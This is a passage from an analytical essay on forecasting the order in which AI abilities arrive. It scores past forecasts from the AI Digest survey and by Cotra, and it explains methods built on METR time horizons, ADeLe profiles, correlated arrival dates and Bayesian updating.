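It is harder to predict which benchmark will *gain* most, because we can't read this directly from the order of the starting scores. Forecasters expected the largest gain over the starting scores in the table on FrontierMath, followed by OSWorld, SWE-bench and Cybench. The actual order was OSWorld, Cybench, FrontierMath, SWE-bench, so they ordered three of the six pairs correctly, the same as guessing would give on average. But OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of the survey, with scores of about 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench. If we measure gains on those two benchmarks from the o3 scores, the forecasters ordered five of the six pairs correctly.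 Four benchmarks are too few to tell which result better reflects the forecasters' skill.

The famous accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. Binksmith and colleagues report that o3 had already beaten the median forecast of the people who answered before its announcement. Those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high, and the combined median was within a point of the result.

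More accurate predictions of scores can still give a less accurate order. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a smaller crowd of 8 to 12 people predicted 89.3% for SWE-bench, 70.8% for OSWorld and 70.3% for Cybench. Their predictions were much closer than the larger crowd's on OSWorld and Cybench, and only slightly further off on SWE-bench. But they ordered only one of the three pairs of benchmarks correctly, while the larger crowd ordered two correctly.

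Scores are only a stand-in for order of arrival, because tests differ in difficulty and a higher percentage on one doesn't mean that ability arrived first. The computer science students who tried OSWorld completed 72.4% of it, and AI had just reached their level by the end of 2025. On Cybench, at least one professional team had solved every task, and AI was at 82%. If the milestone is matching those human results, OSWorld came before Cybench, and the forecasters had that pair in the wrong order.

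### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, she named two tasks in each of five fields: an easier one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored these forecasts on 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

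| Field | About 80% | In August | About 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear, probably not met | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not met, but close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
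| Game design | Make a passable visual novel (a simple story game with choices) | Probably met | Make a game as good as named favourites | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a publishable paper from scratch | Ambiguous, but met "in spirit" |

Each easier task should arrive before each harder one, which gives 25 pairs to check. On Cotra's lenient readings, AI had done three easier tasks (Pokémon, the visual novel and the olympiad problem) and one harder task (the paper). Twelve pairs were right because the three easier tasks came before the four harder tasks AI had not yet done. Two were wrong because the paper came before the two remaining easier tasks, the party and the video. The other 11 were undecided because AI had done both tasks at uncertain dates or had done neither.

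That is about what her probabilities implied. If the ten outcomes were independent, the chance that AI would do a given easier task but not a given harder one by the end of the year is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the chance of the reverse is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Over 25 pairs, that gives an expected 16 pairs in the right order and 1 in the wrong order.

Two of the correctly ordered pairs were easy to predict because they compare tasks within one field. For example, AI was always likely to beat Pokémon before it could play a new game at a top player's level. The other ten compare tasks from different fields, where a surprise was more likely.

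The count changes if we read the two doubtful items more strictly.

| Visual novel | Mathematics paper | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Met | Not met | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Not met | Met | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Not met | Not met | 10 | 0 | 15 |

Every wrong pair involves the paper. If AI hadn't met that milestone, Cotra made no errors of order at all.

Cotra's January wording required AI to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. The objection was reasonable given her wording. Cotra answered that she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

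The January wording for the visual novel requires AI to make the game from a one-paragraph prompt, and Cotra suspects that people did more than that for most of the games sold as AI-made. She counted it anyway because she thought a good agent could do it. She didn't count the party, although she wrote that every component seemed to be there. The count becomes 16 right and 1 wrong if "could probably do it" is enough for both, or 8 right and 3 wrong if both need a documented case.

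Cotra's January post also says that in doubtful cases the AI may spend about as much as a person would charge for the same job. For the party, that limit is about what a human party planner would charge. In August, Cotra wondered whether an agent could manage a party only at a price that no parent would pay.

The standard for one other item, Slay the Spire 2, changed from a top player in the January post to a top player with 50 hours of practice in the August post. The August standard is easier to reach, but AI hadn't reached it, so the count is unaffected.

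The paper had become much easier to score by early December, because a journal would publish a correct solution of the Navier–Stokes problem even if it were very badly written. The lenient reading is therefore now the better one. The Pokémon and olympiad results are unchanged. There is still no known case of an AI planning a wedding, and no well-documented case of one planning a party. Cotra thought AI was on track to make the short video by the end of the year and wouldn't have been very surprised by the long film, so AI may have made either since August without anyone checking it against her wording. The visual novel is still a matter of judgement, and no AI-made game is known to have matched her favourites.

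In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, ndwang (2026) could treat Slay the Spire 2 as a game the model had never seen, because it had only just come out in March. Newer models may have been trained on guides to it, which makes it harder to use as a test. Cotra foresaw this and said the test should then use a similar game released later.

If the short video arrives by 31 December, it will add four correctly ordered pairs, one with each harder task that is still unmet. Its pair with the paper will still be in the wrong order, because the paper came first.

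AI did both mathematics tasks that year and, as far as anyone knows, neither logistics task, but the pairs leave out this striking difference. Cotra gave the olympiad problem and the party 80% each, and the paper and the wedding 20% each. She made no forecast about which field would lead, so this method doesn't score her on it. A forecaster who had ranked the fields by how easily a program can check the result would probably have put mathematics ahead of logistics, though most people who follow AI might have done the same in January 2026 without any theory.

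### Whether a simple trend would have done as well

For the AI Digest benchmarks, the starting scores alone matched the forecasters' order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares a larger set of forecasts, on many subjects, with simple rules. The forecasts come from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a lot, and the combined forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

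These rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that, unlike AI, change slowly. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. The tournament scored how likely people thought each outcome was, not which they thought would come first, so it is only indirect evidence about order.

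Trends can mislead forecasters about AI benchmarks as well. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that its forecasters expected the top SWE-bench score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated SWE-bench scores, some because they expected steep gains to continue until the test was nearly solved. Before o3, FrontierMath was only weeks old, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

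Cotra's ten tasks had no scores to extrapolate either. The nearest equivalent was to assume that the fields that gained most in 2025 would lead again in 2026. That might have put logistics ahead of mathematics, because OSWorld gained most from its starting score among the four percentage benchmarks, and its computer tasks are the closest to the emails, bookings and spreadsheets involved in planning a party. The longer office tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* would have been a better guide, since the best agent completed only about a fifth of them in June 2026, but nobody had those scores in January.

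## How to build a forecast that treats abilities as distinct

People usually want forecasts about tasks AI has barely attempted, and projecting the current order of benchmark scores forward doesn't help with those. A forecaster can instead build the order from separate forecasts. This means defining each ability as a task with stated conditions, listing what it depends on, estimating its date from its own evidence, allowing for causes that would move all the dates together, and only then working out how likely each order is.

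Suppose someone wants to know whether AI will plan weddings before it fixes leaking sinks.

### Defining the tasks and their prerequisites

"Planning" and "plumbing" are too broad to forecast a date for. The milestone for ability A could be that an agent arranges a real wedding for at least fifty guests while people only approve payments. For ability B, it could be that a robot finds and stops a leak under the kitchen sink of a house it has never entered, within two hours and without remote control. (The humanoid robots that operated on pigs would not qualify, because people controlled them remotely.) Both milestones also need a minimum success rate, because an agent that manages one wedding in ten could be judged to have the ability or to lack it, depending on the rate required.

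A benchmark's name isn't a safe substitute for a definition. The ADeLe Team, a group that rates tasks by the abilities they require, checked 14 benchmarks against what their designers meant to measure. None scored above 40%, and nine scored zero, including one called "Reasoning".

Forecasters can use prerequisites to put some abilities in order without statistics. For example, AI can't plan a whole wedding before it can book a caterer. A task's prerequisites also lower the chance that AI will be able to do the whole task by a given date. If a task needs two unrelated skills, and each has an even chance of arriving by 2028, the task has at most a 25% chance of arriving by then.

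It's safest to count an ability as a prerequisite only if the milestone's wording requires it, because engineers may find another way to do the task, as they did with keys and the sense of force.

Lists of prerequisites also tend to be too short. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives podcast interviews as an example. Once AI writes better questions in advance than Epoch's staff do, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups during the conversation. People often notice such an obstacle only when they run into it, so forecasts that reduce a job to its most obvious task usually give dates that are too early.

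### Dates for abilities that have a trend

For tasks that AI can already do at short lengths, the best-developed input is METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, that a model completes half the time. Let $h$ be a model's horizon and $t$ the length of a task. Leaving out lucky guesses, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta \log_2(h/t)\big),$$

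where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index. On METR's own tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6. A model then succeeds about 65% of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon. To succeed 90% of the time, it needs a horizon almost 13 times the length of the task, or 3.7 more doublings. If horizons double every four months, about 15 months separate an agent that succeeds with half its weddings from one that succeeds with nine in ten.

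METR's own tasks are all software and research. To see whether other fields follow the same trend, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, with a separate method for Tesla's self-driving system. In mathematics, science questions and software, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

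If the time horizons of two abilities double at the same rate, the one that is behind stays behind by the same number of months. If the rates differ, the order can depend on the task length the milestone specifies. Suppose the horizon in bookkeeping is 10 minutes and doubles every four months, and the horizon in driving is an hour and doubles every year. AI reaches two-hour drives after 12 months and two-hour bookkeeping jobs after 14. But it reaches 16-hour bookkeeping jobs after 26 months and 16-hour drives after 48.

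Suppose the screen work for the wedding would take a person ten hours. In February 2026, Epoch AI illustrated the gap with a general horizon of about five hours, which would mean a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for computer use. Reaching ten hours from there takes 6.3 to 7.6 doublings, which at four to six months each puts the date between March 2028 and December 2029. Splitting the work into short sessions should make it easier for an agent, but the agent would have to adapt when caterers change their plans. A median of 2028 for A is on the early side but defensible.

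This range is narrower than the data justify. A METR staff note (2026) on the measure's limits gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, which is 14 months of progress at the four-month rate, or about 22 months at the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. METR found the same long-run rate when it updated its tasks in January 2026. One reason for the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, notes that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving.

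Few fields have short horizons, so METR also couldn't tell whether AI would catch up in them or stall. Since then the evidence has been mixed. Agents matched the students' score on OSWorld by the end of 2025, but they failed most of the longer office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* six months later.

Time horizons also make sense only where longer tasks are harder. This is barely true of questions about videos, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of half an hour to an hour. A forecaster can't use the price of a job instead, because OpenAI's o1 model did about as well on expensive freelance programming jobs as on cheap ones. Two of the most common well-paid jobs in America, management and nursing, mostly require skills that METR's benchmarks don't test.

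METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with someone who has little background, such as a new hire or an outside contractor. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work of an experienced wedding planner, who already knows which venues cancel.

### Profiles of tasks and models

A task's length doesn't show what makes it hard. With ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in Nature in 2026, researchers rate a task's demands on 18 preset scales, including attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. They then test a model on many rated tasks to find the level at which it starts to fail on each scale. By comparing those levels with the ratings of a task the model has never tried, they can estimate its chance of success.

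Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models. On kinds of task they had held back, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.80. If you took one task a model got right and one it got wrong, the method would give the higher chance of success to the task the model got right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

ADeLe has an advantage over the general factors that researchers extract from benchmark scores, because people can rate a task before any model can do it. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis finds only abilities on which the models differ. An ability that every current model lacks causes no differences between their scores, so it can't show up as a factor, even though it may be what is stopping AI from planning weddings.

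An ADeLe profile predicts which tasks a given model can do, but not when later models will be able to do the rest. To get dates, a forecaster would need a trend for each of the 18 scales, and the published predictions stop at models such as o1, which were already old by 2026. The first version also covers only language models, so researchers could use it to rate very little of the work in a physical task such as fixing a sink.

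Google DeepMind's proposed jaggedness profiles compare AI with people instead. For each task $i$, Morris and colleagues take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Morris and colleagues calculate $z$, the number of human standard deviations between a model's score and the human average, for each test. They cap it, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman score can't outweigh the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics exam on which people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its $z$ is 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its $z$ is -1.02. The standard deviation of the $z$ values is the model's "jaggedness index", in this case 1.50. Gemini 3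 Pro's index was 0.91, which Morris and colleagues interpret as smoother abilities.

Most of that fall would have happened however good Gemini 3 Pro was at mathematics, because the exam has only 15 questions and a perfect score gives a $z$ of 2.50. If Gemini 3 Pro had earned that score, with its puzzle result unchanged, the index would still have fallen to about 1.0. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of about 0.5, because the highest possible $z$ on the puzzles is 1.57. The example only illustrates the method, but real profiles will have the same problem wherever a test has a low ceiling.

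For forecasting the order in which abilities arrive, the profile is more useful than the index because it shows which abilities are ahead, while the index shows only how uneven they are. Each profile covers only one model, so a forecaster needs several, from successive models on the same tests, to see a trend.

### Dates for abilities without a trend

Ability B has no trend to extend, since no robot is known to have fixed a sink in an unfamiliar house. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do a little. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from first principles about how much data AI can get compared with a person, how expensive feedback is, and how good the brain's methods are.

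His case against extrapolation is historical. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it didn't mention question answering, programming or mathematics. Frey, Osborne and Ng described the AI of their time fairly well, but people who used such descriptions as forecasts missed the abilities that came with new methods.

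The answers to Erdil's questions all suggest a late date for the sink. There are few recordings of what a plumber's hands feel, a robot can get only limited practice because its mistakes can flood a kitchen, and evolution has had a very long time to improve touch and sight. The answers for the wedding are more mixed, since there is little data on the whole job but a lot on writing emails and comparing prices.

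This kind of reasoning produces a ranking more easily than dates, though Erdil also estimates the chance of reaching human-level AI by 2030. He assumes that the computing power needed to find learning methods as good as the brain's is equally likely to be any power of ten between what people have used so far and $10^{45}$ operations. If total use grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the roughly fifteen remaining powers of ten, so the chance of success by then is about 20% before further adjustments. But this estimate is for human-level AI as a whole, so it doesn't help predict whether the wedding or the sink comes first.

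A forecaster could reasonably settle on 2030 for B. Someone else could use the same evidence to argue for 2033.

### Adding a common driver

The two medians, 2028 and 2030, aren't enough to give the probability that A comes first. That also depends on how uncertain each date is and on whether the errors are likely to go in the same direction. Suppose each date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 years, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two dates. The gap between them then has a mean of 2 years and a variance of

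$$3^2 + 3^2 - 2r(3)(3) = 18(1-r),$$

so

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{18(1-r)}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Correlation of the dates | Chance that A comes first | Average gap, in either direction | Chance of a gap over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 3.8 years | 29% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.9 years | 17% |
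| 0.9 | 93% | 2.1 years | 1% |

A forecaster who believes in a strong common driver should therefore both expect shorter gaps and be more confident about the order. When $r$ is 0.9, the two dates share most of their uncertainty. If computing power grows slowly, both dates slip by about the same amount and A still arrives first. The uncertainty specific to each date has a standard deviation of only about one year, which is small compared with the two years between the medians.

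The order becomes hard to predict only if the medians are close too. Suppose someone who holds the threshold view agrees that $r$ is 0.9 but expects B just 0.2 years after A. The chance that A comes first is then only 56%. Someone with this view believes both that the dates move together, which makes the order easier to predict, and that they are close, which makes it harder.

Choosing $r$ is the hardest part. One way is to ask how uncertain each date would still be if we knew exactly how fast computing power and spending will grow and general methods will improve. If the standard deviation would shrink from 3 years to 2, those factors account for $1 - 4/9$ of the variance, so $r$ is about 0.56 and A comes first with a probability of 76%. Correlations between benchmark scores can't substitute for $r$, because they measure whether the same models do well on two tests, not whether two arrival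 dates would be early or late together.

A common driver also changes the forecast less if it affects one ability much more than the other. With standard deviations of 1 year for A and 5 for B, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.9 increases the chance that A comes first only from 65% to 69%. Unequal standard deviations may be more realistic for weddings and sinks, because B's date is mostly guesswork.

The normal curve gives A a 36% chance of having arrived before December 2026, although as far as anyone knows it hadn't. If the dates are independent, excluding the cases in which either ability had already arrived lowers the 68% to about 63%.

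The same arithmetic works on published forecasts that give enough information. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, scored forecasts with one probability each, such as 80% for the child's party by the end of the year. A single probability doesn't determine a median date, because many curves fit it. The Epoch AI writer gave two probabilities for each task. Copying a finished article into the newsletter and the website had a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Writing a publishable article from supplied data had a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

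A normal curve through those points has a standard deviation of about 1.2 years for both tasks. On those curves, the chance that AI can copy the article before it can write one is 62% if the dates are independent and 82% if their correlation is 0.9. The forecaster used METR's figures for the copying task but found no clear trend for writing, and called the writing forecast "vibes-based".

With more than two abilities, it's easiest to have a computer draw thousands of possible sets of dates and count how often each order comes up. Supplying the correlations is harder, because every pair of abilities needs one. The 18 ADeLe scales would make 153 pairs. Morris and colleagues mention a US database of 232 work activities, which would make 26,796 pairs, and a European one of about 14,000 skills, which would make about 98 million. Nobody can estimate that many correlations from a few dozen benchmarks.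 If one common driver accounts for all the correlations, the forecaster needs only one number per ability for how strongly the driver affects it, but still needs some evidence about each ability's own date.

However, a forecaster who uses too few categories, such as one for all computer work, would miss differences like the one described in *Where's my ten minute AGI*. AI could already find information in texts that would take a person days to read when the best systems completed little over 40% of OSWorld tasks that typically took people about two minutes. A sensible compromise is to split a category only when its parts have different trends or would clearly need different data.

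### When a question requires several abilities at once

The forecast for a bundle question depends heavily on how correlated the abilities are. Suppose three abilities each have a 70% chance of arriving by 2028. If they are independent, the chance of having all three by then is $0.7^3$, or 34%. If they always arrive together, it is 70%. With normal distributions, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair gives 47%, and even a correlation of 0.9 gives only 60%. So a forecaster who gives 70% for each ability and also for the whole bundle has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that nothing could delay one ability while the others arrive.

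*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question open on Metaculus since January 2020, requires one system to do four things. It has to pass a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize and solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. It also has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages. Finally, it has to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

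By February 2026, different models had met three of the four parts, according to a tally by Ethan Mollick reported in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Part | First model to meet it | Year of the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | 2020 |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | 2025 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | None by February 2026 | |

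Mollick's count is lenient, because Metaculus requires a single system to do everything and allows fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, a limit outsiders can't check. Still, by that count the first three parts came about five years apart, a long time for abilities that the question treats as signs of one thing.

The order also surprised at least one forecaster. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (May 2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four parts because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. Instead, the last part was a video game from the 1980s. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o played the game without practice. It correctly identified the goal, such as fetching a key, but couldn't carry out the moves. It scored 0, compared with 4,753 for people.

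Forecasts for the bundle did not show any of this. The median was once 2026. By late October 2025 it had moved to October 2027, and at one point in 2026 Metaculus showed June 2028. Some time after May 2026, the question was still open on Metaculus, with a median of 3 September 2027. If Mollick's tally is right, the forecasters of 2026 were mostly predicting when one system would learn one game, and whether anybody would bother to test it under the question's rules. Someone who saw only the dates might instead conclude that general AI had moved two years further away and then come closer again.

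Metaculus has a separate question on the game, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), with a much stricter limit of 30 minutes. At one count it had 61 forecasters, while the bundle has had more than a thousand. Separate questions on all four parts, under the bundle's conditions, would have produced six pairs to score, and forecasters could have seen by 2025 which part was delaying the bundle.

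## How to revise the forecast after seeing progress

When a forecaster has separate dates for two abilities and one arrives, they have to decide whether to revise the date for the other. Suppose an AI agent first plans a wedding two years earlier than forecast. One forecaster concludes that AI in general is moving faster than expected, and also moves up the date for repairing a leaking sink. Another concludes that weddings were easier to plan than they looked, and barely changes the date for the sink. Both responses are reasonable, because the wedding alone isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

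AI researchers have moved their near-term forecasts earlier and their distant ones later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared a survey from late 2019 with the one from 2016. The 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner, including an AI-written bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 answers as Zhang and colleagues combined them (Grace's team had calculated 2049). But among the 49 people from the 2016 survey who answered again, the forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2062 to 2076.

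That second change isn't statistically significant, and the two results come from largely different people. Still, one person could make both revisions without contradicting themselves. If they decide that fiction takes less general ability than they had assumed, they can expect the bestseller sooner without expecting anything else sooner.

### How far to move the second date

In the two-ability model, the correlation $r$ between the dates determines how far B should move. If A arrives at date $a$ instead of its median $m_A$, the expected date for B becomes

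$$m_B + r\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(a - m_A),$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two dates, both 3 years here. The medians were 2028 for the wedding and 2030 for the sink.

| Correlation | B moves forward by | B's new expected date | Expected gap after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 years | 2028.2 | 2.2 years |
| 0.2 | 0.4 years | 2029.6 | 3.6 years |

B's expected date moves earlier in both cases, but by less than A's did, so the expected gap grows from its original 2 years. The gap grows here because the standard deviations are equal. If they were 2 years for A and 4 for B, with $r$ at 0.9, each year that A came early would move B's expected date 1.8 years earlier, and the gap would shrink.

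In early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The main surprise was AI's performance on very large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The paper estimated that AI could complete half of such tasks at lengths that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years.

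The same evidence showed that AI was more uneven than the writer had thought. The time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's, while the writer had expected it to be about 4 times as long. AI's taste and judgement also seemed to be improving much more slowly than its general skill as an agent. So this ability was easier than expected, which is a reason to lower $r$, but the writer still moved the forecast for the automation of AI research to an earlier date.

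One reason was that progress had been faster than expected, which is the common driver again. Another was that AI research includes some of this software work, so better coding agents could speed up the research. This direct effect of A on B, which a wedding-planning agent would not have on the development of a robot plumber, would bring B closer even without a common driver.

The model uses normal curves, which are symmetric, but dates for difficult milestones usually have a long tail on the late side. The difference between two medians is then larger than the median gap. Redwood Research gives an example with two later milestones, one for AI research and one for AI that beats top experts at everything. The medians are about 3.5 years apart, but the writer's median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years, if the first arrives before 2035. Someone who expected a gap of 3.5 years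 would wrongly treat a gap of 1.75 years as surprising.

### Revising the correlation

The date of A carries no information about $r$, because A has the same spread of possible dates whatever $r$ is. The forecaster has to wait for B and look at the gap. In the model, the gap has a mean of 2 years and a variance of $18(1-r)$, so its standard deviation is 1.3 years if $r$ is 0.9 and 3.8 years if $r$ is 0.2. If the actual gap differs from 2 years by $x$, the odds in favour of 0.2 over 0.9 change by a factor of

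$$\sqrt{\frac{1.8}{14.4}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{x^2}{2 \times 1.8} - \frac{x^2}{2 \times 14.4}\right).$$

A gap 4 years longer than expected favours a correlation of 0.2 over 0.9 by a factor of about 17, so a forecaster who had thought the two values equally likely should now be about 95% confident in 0.2. If the gap is off by only 1 year, the factor is 0.45, which favours 0.9 by about 2 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to 69%. A close match is weaker evidence because a low correlation also produces close matches fairly often, whereas a high correlation almost never produces a gap 4 years longer than expected.

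Often capability A has arrived but B hasn't, so the forecaster knows only the minimum length of the gap. Anyone comparing famous theorems with weddings in late 2026 is in this position. The forecaster then has to compare how likely a gap *at least* that long is under each hypothesis.

| Years since A, with no B | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 to 1 for 0.9 |
| 2 | Even |
| 4 | 4.4 to 1 for 0.2 |
| 5 | 17 to 1 for 0.2 |
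| 6 | About 100 to 1 for 0.2 |

For the first two years after A, the absence of B is no evidence against a high correlation, but after that the odds shift quickly toward a low one. Six years without B is much stronger evidence for a low correlation than B arriving after exactly six, since the gap may turn out to be far longer. If B is still absent four years after A, the expected remaining wait is about 7 months for $r$ = 0.9 and about 2.4 years for $r$ = 0.2.

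Forecasters shouldn't take odds of 100 to 1 literally, because they come from the thin tails of the normal curve and assume that the medians were right. If B's median should have been 2032, a gap of six years would be only two years off, and would favour neither value of the correlation. A forecaster can't tell a low correlation from a bad median using one pair of abilities, but with twenty abilities can check whether those that came early tended to do so together.

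### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster who expects the next result to push a probability up should ask why it isn't higher already. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gives the rule and a short derivation. For any hypothesis $H$ and any possible observation $E$,

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E).$$

A forecaster's present belief must equal the average of their possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. They therefore can't expect, on average, to become more confident in it.

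Suppose $r$ is either 0.9 or 0.2, with a 50% chance of each. There is then a 63% chance that the gap will be within 2 years of the expected one. If it is, the probability that $r$ is 0.9 rises to 68%; otherwise it falls to 19%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is $0.63 \times 0.68 + 0.37 \times 0.19$, which equals the original 50% apart from rounding.

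This forecaster will probably become more confident in $H$, which is fine because a less likely but larger fall in confidence balances the rise. So the *direction* of an update can be predictable even though the average update must be zero. The same happens with deadlines. The probability that AI will plan a wedding by the end of 2028 should fall a little each month that it doesn't, and jump to 100% if it does.

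Evidence also tends to favour whatever is true. In an example from Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a hypothesis that starts at 50% rises to 60% on average if it is true and falls to 40% if it is false. A belief that has risen gradually for years may therefore have been updated correctly. People sometimes advise jumping straight to the end of such a trend, but *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* disputes this.

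*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) points out that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If your probability is 5% and you think there is a 60% chance that it will reach 10%, the average of your future probabilities is at least 6%, so 5% is too low.

Yudkowsky applied the rule to himself in 2023. GPT-4 was more capable than he had thought a language model could become mainly by being made larger. He revised his forecast to allow for further surprises, so as not to be "predictably updating in the same direction every time like an idiot". He was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 wouldn't end the world. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 49 of the 50 physics calculations, and the world hasn't ended. By the same rule, he should now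 revise his forecast slightly in the other direction.

### Whether the details all point one way

In 2021, however, Yudkowsky made a claim that seemed to break the rule. He told Ngo that learning *anything* specific about how the first AGI uses computing power would move people away from estimating its needs by comparison with the brain. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) explains how this can be consistent with the rule. If almost every fact you might learn would move your belief in the same direction, your current belief is wrong and you should change it now. A commenter gives the example of project planning. People expect some setback, and any particular setback would cause a delay, but they still plan as if there will be no setbacks.

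The logic is sound, but it applies only if the facts consistently favor one side, and Ngo had a counterexample. He had once been fairly convinced that AI's abilities would take off suddenly because human abilities had, by evolutionary standards. Studying the details moved him away from Yudkowsky's view, because he concluded that the human takeoff was partly due to a sharp change in culture, which AI training wouldn't repeat.

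Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages humans lacked, such as being able to use more and more computing power. Ngo had looked into that too, and found that it was hard to improve a trained network's performance by giving it more computing power when it ran. Yudkowsky answered that somebody would probably invent a design without this limit before general intelligence arrived. He was right, as companies began building models in about 2024 that do better when they reason for longer. But one correct guess doesn't show that every detail supports his view, and Ngo's point about culture is still valid.

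Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which Yudkowsky attacked, estimated AGI's computing needs partly from the brain and put its arrival around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the report's assumptions with later data. Her report and a successor model projected that effective computing power, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. With the newer figures, the successor model puts AGI in 2030.

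The details moved the date in the direction Yudkowsky expected, but for a different reason. He had predicted that a new paradigm would make such calculations irrelevant, and by early 2026 none had. The comparison with the brain held up reasonably well. The largest error was in Cotra's estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress, which she had based mainly on one paper about image recognition and had said she'd spent little time on. Since better algorithms help with many abilities, correcting this estimate changes when those abilities are forecast to arrive much more than it changes their order.

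### Misremembered forecasts and changed milestones

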